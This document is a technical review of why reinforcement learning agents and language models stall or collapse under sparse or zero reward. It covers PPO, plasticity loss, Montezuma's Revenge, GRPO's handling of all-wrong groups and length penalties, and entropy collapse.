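Limiting the size of each update kept REINFORCE at a high reward in every run, as did a smoother output function with a suitable learning rate. Some actor-critic runs collapsed even with both changes, because small updates in the wrong direction still lead to a bad policy. With three runs per setting, these results show that the collapse can happen but give little idea of how common it is.

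### Do unrewarded updates freeze the policy?

In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents on a simplified real-time strategy game with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm with a learned value function. Some agents never learned anything useful, and their policies had low entropy. Huang and Ontañón hypothesized that many updates on unrewarded attempts had made the policies converge too early.

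At first sight this contradicts the rule that zero reward means zero update. PPO, however, builds its advantages from differences of the form

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

If the reward $r$ is 0 but the network estimates $V(s)$ at 0.05 and $V(s')$ at 0.02, then $\delta$ is about −0.03 and the policy changes. Like those of any learned baseline, these estimation errors don't favour waiting, but they could still narrow the policy to an arbitrary behaviour.

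The proposed fix skips the update whenever a batch contains no reward. Huang and Ontañón tried it on agents that learned from the sparse reward alone and on agents that first copied the actions of a helper with a more generous reward. The scores below are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations.

| Agent and task | All updates | Unrewarded updates skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Brief guidance, producing combat units | 2.95 ± 4.48 | 9.48 ± 0.51 |
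| Long guidance, producing combat units | 8.31 ± 2.62 | 6.96 ± 4.04 |
| Long guidance, defeating a random enemy | 0.11 ± 0.35 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
| No guidance, learning to attack | 3.30 ± 5.04 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

Huang and Ontañón call these results inconclusive. The last row is the strongest evidence against a general rule, because it concerns the agents with the least reward. Without skipping, three runs scoring 11 and seven scoring nothing would give the average of 3.30 and deviation of 5.04. With skipping, no run succeeded. Perhaps the aimless updates sometimes led a policy to the reward, while a policy that skipped them stayed where it started. Skipping also removes the entropy bonus for that batch, which would have kept the policy spread out. The scores alone can't separate these effects.

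### When the network can no longer respond

In the cases described so far, the network could still have learned from a useful signal. But several groups have found that a network's *plasticity*, its ability to learn new things quickly from further training, declines during reinforcement learning. If it declines during a long stretch without reward, the network may be unable to learn from the first reward when it comes.

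Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason why zero reward in particular could do this. A value network turns each situation into a list of numbers, its *features*, and computes its estimates as weighted sums of them. Without reward, the training target for each estimate is $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next situation. All the estimates therefore shrink towards zero, which can happen through the features themselves shrinking.

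In an idealized model with infinitely many outputs and fixed output weights, the features at time $t$ are

$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}\,\Phi_0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $P$ contains the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a feature that is the same in every situation halves every 69 units of training time. A pattern of differences between situations that fades by half with each transition halves every 1.4 units. The network thus loses the ability to tell situations apart long before its features vanish altogether.

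Real networks have finitely many outputs and adjustable weights, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. Many also use units that output zero and pass on no gradient whenever their input is negative. Features that stay near zero can get stuck in this state.

If all the features are zero, each action's estimated value is the same in every situation. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate then repeats one action everywhere, except when it explores at random. That action could be a no-op, but it could also be walking into a wall.

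Lyle and colleagues counted how many independent directions the features spanned in agents trained on Atari games. The count fell consistently in games with sparse reward, most severely for an agent with many outputs that all had to fit zero, as the model predicts. One agent on a sparse-reward version of Pong began to learn only after its features had recovered. To counter the problem, Lyle and colleagues added a penalty that keeps some functions of the features near their initial values. The penalty improved scores on several sparse-reward games but slowed learning on some others.

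Plasticity can also decline when reward is plentiful, so a long run of zero reward isn't necessary for the damage. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant that received a reward at every step for walking. Under PPO, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although the task never changed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, and most of its network's units had become inactive. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar collapse of activity in value-learning agents whose environment kept changing.

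The effect of network size also varies. In Lyle and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, larger networks resisted the decline. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found clear losses in large networks with all their connections, but much smaller losses in those with many connections removed.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a PPO agent may become hard to train because it first starts to explore less. Their agents explore by adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the network's chosen action. The gradient grows roughly as $1/\sigma$ and the curvature of the objective as $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about ten times larger and the curvature a hundred times larger, so steps that used to be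 safe overshoot. Grieco and colleagues also say that there is no consensus on the causes of plasticity loss, and *AltNet* (2025) calls the precise cause unknown.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC agents on three simulated walking and running tasks with noisy sensors and motors. Periodically resetting the networks helped on the two harder tasks, but in the most difficult conditions the main failure was diverging value estimates, and gradual loss of plasticity mattered less. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) is closer to this question because it uses a maze with no reward. Its agents needed partial resets to keep exploring, but they were pursuing a bonus for reducing uncertainty, so their targets kept changing instead of staying at zero.

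None of these later experiments measures how quickly a network responds to reward after a long period without any. Lyle and colleagues' account therefore remains the most direct explanation of how zero rewards could damage a network. It has good support in some Atari games, but there is little evidence for it elsewhere.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known unrewarded agents played *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer searches a labyrinth for keys and treasure. To get the first key, the player must go down two ladders, cross the screen over a suspended platform, jump over a monster and climb another ladder. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) reports that no learning agent of the time did better at the game than random play. The standard agent, DQN, picked one of 18 actions every four frames and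 explored by choosing at random.

Hosu and Rebedea point out that this game doesn't penalize standing still. In Pong, an agent that does nothing soon loses points, so it learns to value the no-op less. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the no-op keeps its neutral value, and long idle stretches fill the memory of past experience from which DQN learns. This explains why agents did not learn to avoid waiting, but not why they would come to prefer it, because walking around without finding the key also scores zero.

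Poor features, as well as poor exploration, held the agent back. Lyle and colleagues added their penalty on the features to Double DQN, which had earned no reward throughout training, without changing its random exploration. The agent began to score, and late in training it overtook Rainbow, which explores in a more elaborate way. Either the agent had already been reaching rewards that its network could not learn from, or the improved features also changed where it went.

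Hosu and Rebedea addressed this by starting each attempt from one of 100 positions saved from a human player's game, some of them close to a reward. They also cut attempts to 30 seconds so that idle agents would not fill the memory. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda and colleagues trained an agent that passed the average human score without human demonstrations by giving it a bonus reward for unfamiliar screens. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, kept an archive of the places it had reached. It returned to one of them before exploring further, so it did not have to repeat the whole journey by chance to find anything new. It then trained a policy to reproduce the best routes reliably. A version with some built-in knowledge of the game beat the human world record.

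## What happens to a language model when every attempt fails?

A language model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries is in a similar position to an agent looking for the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Until it happens to succeed, promising and hopeless attempts earn the same reward. Under GRPO, a success affects training only if the same group of attempts also contains a failure.

Suppose each answer to a prompt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $G$ answers are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance that the group carries any signal is what remains:

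$$P_{\text{signal}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With groups of eight answers, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 99% when the success rate $p$ is 0.5, 57% at $p = 0.1$, 7.7% at $p = 0.01$ and 0.8% at $p = 0.001$. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, note that for small $p$ this chance is roughly $Gp$, where $G$ is the group size. Increasing the group size to 64 raises the chance at $p = 0.001$ nearly eightfold, to about 6.2%, but takes eight times as many answers. Larger groups don't help if $p$ is exactly zero, because every answer fails.

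When a success does come, its effect is substantial. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if $k$ of the $G$ answers are right and rewards are 0 or 1, the update from one prompt is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big)$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average direction that makes the right answers more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. The result leaves out clipping and the KL anchor. In a group of eight, the factor in front is 0.50 for an even split, 0.33 for a single success, and zero when $k$ is 0 or 8.

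### How often this happens in practice

A model's average success rate is a poor guide to how many groups carry a signal. If a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half, its average is 50%, but the rewards within each group are identical. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Early in training, the model failed every logged attempt at 57.5% of the problems and succeeded in every attempt at 22.5%. Among groups of two attempts, 90% had identical rewards, compared with the 56% expected from the average success rate.

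There are several other measurements. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, examined the logs of a run on MATH, a set of competition problems. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) counted only all-wrong groups. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition maths. Bay and Yearick calculated the share for Big-Math, which has 215,608 problems, from another model's 64 recorded attempts at each problem.

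| Measurement | Group size | Identical rewards | Of all groups or steps, all wrong | Of all groups or steps, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 16,882 steps | 8 | 58.77% | – | – |
| Nie and colleagues, 800 groups from one run | 4 | 69.25% | 54.75% | 14.50% |
| Verma, steps | 8 | – | about 70% | – |
| *Don't Waste Mistakes*, groups | 16 | – | nearly 45% early, about 35% at the end | – |
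| Bay and Yearick, calculated | 8 | 44% | – | – |

In Nie and colleagues' run, about four in five of the uninformative groups contained only wrong answers. Yu and colleagues' figure, which rose from 53.6% to 61.8% during training, counts both all-wrong and all-correct groups, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the model was failing more. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the share of uninformative groups rose because the model came to solve more and more problems on every attempt.

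A group in which every attempt fails adds nothing to the update, so it doesn't teach the model to prefer a blank answer. In Nie and colleagues' run with ordinary GRPO advantages, the average reward stayed between about 0.25 and 0.40 for 200 steps. The models had stalled, but they still solved as many problems as before, with test accuracy averaging 28.4% across seven such runs, compared with 25.5% before training.

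The model's behaviour on an unsolved problem can still change, because it uses the same weights for every problem and training on the mixed groups continues to adjust them. Verma had drafted an order to stop the 32-billion-parameter run before noticing that the other steps had an average reward of 0.48 and that the model was learning from them.

### How a tiny penalty takes over

The stall ends as soon as something other than correctness makes the rewards in a group differ. Suppose four answers are all wrong, and the designer subtracts 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 for their length. The mean reward is −0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0112, so the advantages are

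$$+1.34,\quad +0.45,\quad -0.45,\quad -1.34$$

Penalties of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give the same four numbers, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only if the penalties are about as tiny.)

If a right answer that earns 1 and has no penalty replaces the shortest one, it gets +1.73, and the three wrong answers get −0.55, −0.58 and −0.60. Length hardly matters in this group because the gap between right and wrong dominates the standard deviation. The length penalty has a large effect only when correctness doesn't distinguish the answers. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same result for any small extra reward that varies within a group whose main rewards are all equal.

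*CoRPO* (2025) points out that a failed answer gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above its group's average. In the example, the model becomes more likely to produce the shortest wrong answer, as well as less likely to produce the longest. If $p$ is 0.001 and groups have eight answers, about eight groups in every thousand contain a correct answer and push the model towards correctness, while the other 992 push it towards brevity. The model also becomes more likely to say "I don't know" if that answer escapes the penalty for being wrong.

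At such a low $p$, giving up might be optimal anyway. But the division also makes models give up when they shouldn't. Suppose a model can either reason at length, which has a penalty of 0.04 and succeeds with probability $p$, or give a short answer, which has a penalty of 0.01 and always fails. Reasoning earns $p - 0.04$ on average and the short answer earns −0.01, so reasoning is better whenever $p$ exceeds 3%.

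GRPO applies a very different threshold. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. If a group contains one long answer and one short one, the long answer gets +1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, which averages $2p - 1$. Groups with two answers of the same kind don't affect the choice between long and short. The updates therefore favour the short answer whenever $p$ is below 50%, however small the penalty. With groups of four, the threshold is about 39% when the model picks each kind half the time, and it approaches 50% as long answers become rarer.

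A model that would succeed 30% of the time therefore learns to stop trying. This is mistaken inaction, but it begins differently from the hot stove effect, because the model's rewards include plenty of successes and the division discards how much they are worth.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, observed a collapse of this sort in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems in groups of 16. One version of the reward subtracted up to 0.3 from each answer's score in proportion to the answer's length. After 1,200 steps, answers to the 500 test problems had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 561, and accuracy had fallen from 88.8% to 68.0%. With a reward for correctness and no length penalty, accuracy was still 88.8% after 1,000 steps, and answers were 4,091 tokens long.

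Three further runs combined a bonus for short right answers with a length-dependent term for wrong ones, at a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. All three collapsed, ending with accuracies between 62% and 66%. These runs are weaker evidence for the mechanism, because the printed formula penalizes short wrong answers the most, whereas Lee and colleagues' explanation depends on it penalizing long ones. Without the term for wrong answers, one run did not collapse but another fell to 59.6%, so failure was not the only cause. A model this accurate probably produces many groups in which every answer is right, and there the division enlarges the bonus for short answers in the same way.

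No advantage in a group of $G$ answers can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 3.9 for 16 answers. This contradicts Lee and colleagues' further claim that advantages grow without limit as the answers in an all-wrong group approach the same length. Updates of ordinary size, repeated in the same direction over hundreds of steps, are enough to explain the collapse. The collapsed models stopped reasoning too early, but they still solved most of the test problems.

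### Which variants of GRPO avoid the drift

Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The four wrong answers then have advantages of +0.015, +0.005, −0.005 and −0.015, while a single right answer among three unpenalized wrong ones has +0.75. On average, the update is proportional to the actual difference in reward, so the threshold in the example returns to 3%. Groups of wrong answers with equal rewards still give no signal.

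Leaving out the division slows learning on hard problems. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 problems, the quarter that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy and took many values, but argues that removing it matters little when rewards are sparse and noise-free.

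Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats length. As Verma explains, the original method averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, so a long wrong answer has a smaller penalty per token than a short one. By itself, this favours long wrong answers over short ones.

Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained language models to recommend items, with a reward equal to the share of people who had named each item. Dividing by each group's standard deviation could give an item named by one person in 40 the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One such run diverged after about 850 steps, although a run with a different model and a control on length did not. With the batch's standard deviation, training kept improving. This protection depends on some answers in the batch succeeding, because if they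 all fail, the batch's standard deviation also reflects only the penalties.

DAPO, another method from 2025, uses *dynamic sampling*, which discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. This stops the drift if the filter checks correctness. If it checks only whether the rewards differ, the four wrong answers with different length penalties pass the filter and still get full-sized advantages.

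Dynamic sampling uses more computation instead of changing the update. Filling one place in the batch takes $1/P_{\text{signal}}$ groups on average. For groups of eight, that is about 13 groups at $p = 0.01$ and 125 at $p = 0.001$. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dynamic sampling learned faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The model still learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

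The designer can also penalize length only in right answers. Groups with only wrong answers then have equal rewards again, so the model stops learning from them instead of drifting. This doesn't prevent a collapse that starts from the right answers, as Lee and colleagues' second run without the wrong-answer term shows.

### Is there usable information in an all-wrong group?

Eight wrong answers do reveal something, namely eight things not to write. Nie and colleagues use this by replacing GRPO's advantage with a *sign advantage*, which is +1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one regardless of the rest of the group. They prove that with $q = 1 - p$, all-wrong groups then contribute on average

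$$q^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

to the update, which is a step towards a higher chance of success. The group fails entirely with probability $q^G$. The direction that makes a randomly drawn wrong answer more likely is, on average, $\nabla_\theta \log q = -\nabla_\theta p / q$. The advantage of −1 reverses it, and multiplying the two gives the result. Lowering the probability of failures, averaged over all the failures the model might have produced, therefore raises the probability of success.

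The signal is weak when successes are rare because $\nabla_\theta p$ is tiny, even though $q^{G-1}$ is 0.93 for $p = 0.01$ and groups of eight. Suppose a model chooses evenly among 1,000 answers, one of which is right, and each answer has its own adjustable score. Lowering the score of one wrong answer is a full-sized update, but the right answer receives only 1/999 of the probability this frees, and the other wrong answers receive the rest. When $p$ is zero, the average update is zero but each individual update is not, so the model moves in random directions.

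In a language model, the freed probability may not go to other sensible answers. Answers share words, steps and weights, and a wrong answer usually contains much that is right. Yu and colleagues had another language model judge the individual steps in answers to 500 problems, and it rated 51.5% of the steps in the failed answers as correct. Penalizing a whole answer makes its correct steps less likely too. *TTPO* (2026) notes that positive updates from successful answers normally offset this damage, but are missing when a model trains only on failures. It therefore penalizes only half the tokens in each failed answer, chosen mainly because the model had given them a low probability. In an extreme case of the damage, the outputs of Prakash and Buvanesh's models turned into repeated characters under heavy penalties for failure.

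In Nie and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K with groups of four, the sign advantage nevertheless reached 73.8% on average over seven runs, compared with 28.4% for the ordinary advantage with division. (They call that baseline DrGRPO, although Dr. GRPO itself leaves the division out.) In one run, the share of all-wrong groups fell from 70% to 10%. A weaker version, which gave each answer in an all-wrong group −1/4 instead of −1, reached 45.9%.

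Several things limit what these numbers say about failure:

- The sign advantage also changes the updates from mixed and all-right groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the all-wrong ones.
- The untrained model scored 25.5% in the main evaluation but 81.4% in a separate one, which sampled answers to 200 of the questions and allowed up to 512 tokens. There the sign advantage scored 93.2% and the ordinary one 85.3%. Much of the 45-point gain may therefore reflect learning to answer in the way the main evaluation required.
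- With groups of eight and somewhat different training settings, the ordinary advantage reached 81.7% and the sign advantage 85.8%. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the sign advantage did worse in groups of eight, at 29.3% compared with 32.3% over three runs each.

The result most relevant to a model that always fails comes from a 2-billion-parameter model that scored 17.4% both before and after 200 training steps with the sign advantage. Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the model having almost no chance of success on most of the problems, as their formula predicts.

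Other methods treat all-wrong groups more cautiously. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, also start from a sign advantage, but they scale the penalty on wrong answers by the ratio of right to wrong answers, so the upward and downward pushes balance. With one right answer in 16, each wrong answer gets 1/15 of the full penalty. With no right answers, the penalty is zero and learning stalls again.

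Yu and colleagues compare the model with its starting policy, token by token. When every attempt in a group is wrong, their method makes the model less likely to use tokens it has come to favour during training, and more likely to use those it has moved away from. This resembles a KL anchor that acts most strongly after failure, so it can undo harmful drift but provides no information about the right answer. The complete method, which also changes the updates from groups with both right and wrong attempts, raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 18.1% to 22.9%.

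For a problem with $p = 0$, information about the right answer has to come from outside the group. Xia and colleagues, for example, add hints to the prompt once all attempts have failed.

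## How does falling entropy stop an agent from recovering?

A right answer that never appears during training may have been fairly likely at the start, because training can make an action rare by concentrating the policy on others. This concentration lowers the policy's entropy, and a fall towards zero is called *entropy collapse*.

### Why reinforcing a likely action lowers entropy

Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It stores a score $z_v$ for each action $v$, and each probability is proportional to $e^{z_v}$. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, give the effect of one policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ after the agent takes action $a$ with advantage $A$:

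$$\Delta z_v = \eta A\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v=a] - \pi_v\big)$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. With $\eta A = 0.5$, reinforcing the most likely action changes the probabilities to about 0.75, 0.17 and 0.09 and lowers the entropy from 0.80 to 0.73. Reinforcing the least likely action instead changes them to 0.59, 0.22 and 0.19 and raises the entropy to 0.96.

*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that negative advantages affect entropy in the opposite way to positive ones. Suppressing an action raises entropy if the action was likely and lowers it if the action was unlikely. A robot that waits 90% of the time and loses reward when it drives therefore becomes even more likely to wait.

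Luo and colleagues attribute collapse to frequency: the policy samples likely words more often, so most of the words it reinforces are likely ones. Frequency alone isn't enough, though. They also prove that if every action had the same advantage, the rises and falls would cancel on average, because rare actions have larger effects. Entropy falls only if likely actions also tend to have higher advantages, which follows in three steps:

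1. Raising the score of action $v$ changes the entropy $H$ at the rate $\pi_v(-\log \pi_v - H)$. This is positive for actions rarer than average and negative for common ones.
2. Averaged over the actions the policy might take, the score of $v$ changes by $\eta\,\pi_v A_v$.
3. Multiplying the two and adding up over all actions gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a \mid s),\ \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

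Cui, Zhang and colleagues introduced this covariance result in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), and *CE-GPPO* (2025) gives a full derivation. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. If every attempt earns the same reward, the covariance is zero and entropy doesn't change.

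### How long it takes to revive a rare action

Now the robot chooses only between driving, which always earns 1, and waiting, which earns 0. A single score $u$ sets the probability of driving, $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Each drive raises $u$ by $\eta(1-p)$, so the average update is $\eta\,p(1-p)$. The last column of the table follows this average update with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$.

| Probability of driving | Entropy | Choices per expected drive | Policy-gradient term $p(1-p)$ | Choices needed to reach 50% |
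|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 10 | 0.09 | about 130 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 100 | 0.0099 | about 1,080 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | about 10,100 |

As the probability of driving falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the policy-gradient term shrinks 90-fold. A given change in score also moves a small probability less, so the probability itself rises about 8,100 times more slowly at first. GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage, but its average update in groups of eight still shrinks about 80-fold because the agent never drives in most groups.

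The robot can still recover, since its probability of driving never reaches zero, but the training run may end first. At $p = 0.001$, there is a 37% chance that it never drives in 1,000 choices.

Recovery is less likely if success requires a sequence of actions. A robot that must choose to drive 20 times in a row succeeds in 12% of attempts if it drives with probability 0.9 at each step, but in only about one in a million if that probability is 0.5. A policy can therefore have the highest possible entropy at each step and still almost never reach the reward.

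### Does performance run out when entropy does?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL anchor. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, their models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Performance $R$ followed the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. At zero entropy the curve reaches $b - a$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling. On their account, training trades entropy for performance and stops making progress when the entropy is gone.

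The curve doesn't prove that low entropy causes the plateau. A model that learns to avoid mistakes also becomes more certain, so performance would rise as entropy fell even if the variety it lost had been useless. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes conflicting findings and treats a direct causal link as an open question.

Two studies from 2026 deliberately changed entropy instead of only measuring it. In May, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. The model's entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero. The same happened under *strict on-policy* training, which updates the model once per batch of fresh answers instead of eight times, so outdated samples weren't the cause.

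Their method, OPEFO, estimates how much each word's update will raise or lower entropy. If the rises in a batch total $U$ and the falls total $D$, it multiplies the entropy-raising updates by $1+\lambda$ and the others by $1-\lambda$, with

$$\lambda = \frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

If the falls total 3 and the rises total 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and both sides come to 1.5. Over a whole run, however, $\lambda$ averaged only 0.001, which corresponds to falls exceeding rises by about 0.2%. A bias this small can cause entropy to collapse if it persists, which fits a proof by Luo and colleagues that a slight reweighting is enough to reverse the direction of entropy for long answers and large batches.

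The table gives Xu and colleagues' results for the main interventions. The last column is the estimated share of 30 competition problems that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

| Method | What it changes | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 45.5% | 65.6% |
| Strict on-policy GRPO | One update per batch | 50.1% | 66.5% |
| Entropy bonus | Adds a reward for spread-out choices | 47.8% | 54.9% |
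| Asymmetric clipping | Lets unlikely words gain more probability per batch | 49.8% | 63.3% |
| Clip-Cov | Blocks updates to some words with high covariance | 50.7% | 64.7% |
| KL-Cov | Penalizes changes to words with high covariance | 50.5% | 65.5% |
| OPEFO | Balances entropy-raising and entropy-lowering updates | 52.4% | 68.4% |

Strict GRPO's result fits poorly with the idea of a ceiling, because its entropy collapsed and it still beat the entropy bonus and asymmetric clipping in both columns. OPEFO did better still, but it led strict GRPO by less than one problem in the last column. Xu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on the test problems, so the table doesn't show any later decline.

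The other study, *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, April 2026), presents a method called Entrocraft. It drops answers with positive advantages when entropy is below a target range, and answers with negative advantages when entropy is above it. This works because models are consistently more confident in their better answers, so reinforcing those answers usually lowers entropy.

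Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on up to 400,000 maths samples. Between 100,000 and 400,000 samples, GRPO's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a hard school competition, fell from 9.9% to 9.4%, while Entrocraft's rose from 13.1% to 16.2%. When entropy was held at 0.5, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples. The best schedule steadily lowered entropy from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2. This is good evidence that controlling entropy can prolong learning, but it doesn't support keeping entropy as high as possible.

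### What the interventions can and cannot restart

An entropy bonus gives the agent a reason to try an action even if the action has never paid. Suppose every drive so far has failed and lost the robot 0.1. With a bonus of weight $\beta$, the policy that does best on this evidence drives with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.1/\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 0.05$, the robot chooses to drive 12% of the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, it does so 0.0045% of the time, or about once in 22,000 choices. A weak bonus therefore leaves the robot nearly motionless. A strong bonus makes it drive more often, but also raises the probability of actions that should be rare. In Xu and colleagues' run with a weight of 0.01, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps, and the answers became much longer.

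Asymmetric clipping, or *clip-higher*, raises the limit on how far a batch can increase a word's probability. With the usual limit of 1.2 times, a word at 0.01 can reach 0.012 before its update stops, and with a limit of 1.28 it can reach 0.0128. A word at 0.9 would reach 1 before either limit, so the change helps only less likely words. Clip-higher has little effect in strict on-policy training, because the model updates only once per batch, before any probabilities have moved.

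Clip-Cov and KL-Cov act on the few words that contribute most to the covariance. In Cui and colleagues' own tests, Clip-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 45.8% to 50.3% and KL-Cov raised it to 52.2%, compared with 47.2% for clip-higher. Verma found that Clip-Cov slowed collapse but did not always prevent it. One run with Clip-Cov did well early on, but its answers later got shorter. Another run, without Clip-Cov, kept its entropy, but its accuracy rose and fell repeatedly.

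Most of these methods can preserve variety only while rewards still differ between attempts. Clip-higher, Clip-Cov, OPEFO and Entrocraft all limit, rescale or select updates that come from advantages, so they do nothing when every attempt fails. An entropy bonus still changes the policy in that case, but it doesn't indicate which unlikely action is useful.

Removing all the entropy-lowering updates doesn't work either. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the updates that raise entropy, the model's outputs stayed varied, but it learned the task poorly. With only the entropy-lowering updates, reward improved early, but then the model stopped exploring.

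### Too much supervised training

A policy can lose much of its variety before reinforcement learning begins. Developers usually first train a model to imitate worked solutions (*supervised fine-tuning*), then pick the version with the best score. Aphale and Liu (2026) tested this selection rule in June on a 3-billion-parameter coding model, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They trained the model on 5,000 problems for 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data, then ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning (GRPO) from each version, with three random seeds.

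| Measure | 1.0 passes | 5.8 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt before GRPO | 15.1% | 18.7% |
| Entropy before GRPO | 0.227 | 0.120 |
| Highest share of test problems solved within ten attempts during GRPO | 80.6% | 48.1% |

The version that looked best before GRPO thus did worst during it. In one run, its success rate per attempt fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. At 2.0%, about 85% of groups of eight attempts would contain only failures and yield no gradient. Aphale and Liu calculated the 85% from the success rate instead of counting groups, and they measured that rate on 40 test problems, not the training problems. If the training problems had the same average success rate but varied in difficulty, the share of groups with only failures would be even higher.

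Four versions of a second model, with 6.7 billion parameters, started with success rates between 35% and 41%. At those rates, at most about 3% of groups produce no gradient, and all four versions improved slightly under GRPO.

Aphale and Liu describe a cycle in which low entropy makes the answers in a group alike, identical rewards remove the gradient, and the model deteriorates further. This cycle explains the fall from 8.5% to 2.0% poorly, because sampling near-identical answers makes a group's rewards more alike but doesn't by itself make the answers worse. The model also kept changing afterwards, and the share of problems it solved within ten attempts rose from 17.6% at step 200 to 33.1% at step 400. A final evaluation with 128 attempts per problem showed a much smaller gap between the two versions, 59.7% against 55.3%, and all five versions of the smaller model scored lower than before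 GRPO.

Raising the entropy artificially did not help. Aphale and Liu used *label smoothing*, which trains the model to leave some probability on every word in its vocabulary. The smoothed model had a 60.0% success rate before GRPO, but during GRPO it never solved more than 21.4% of the test problems within ten attempts. Label smoothing had spread the extra probability across words in general, without favoring those that lead to other correct solutions.

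### Varied wording, empty reasoning

Language-model agents that act over several turns show a related failure. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a box-pushing puzzle, a walk across a slippery frozen lake and a choice between two slot machines. Early in training, the models reasoned about the slot machines in varied ways, but later they repeated fixed phrases. *RAGEN* calls this pattern the *Echo Trap* and suggests that training had amplified whichever phrases happened to accompany a reward.

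A sharp drop in the spread of rewards was an early sign of collapse. On the frozen lake task with PPO, the drop came at step 40, while performance was still near its best, and average reward collapsed at step 90. Training only on the half of the prompts with the most varied rewards avoided the collapse. Entropy was a less consistent sign, because it rose or fluctuated in some failing runs instead of falling.

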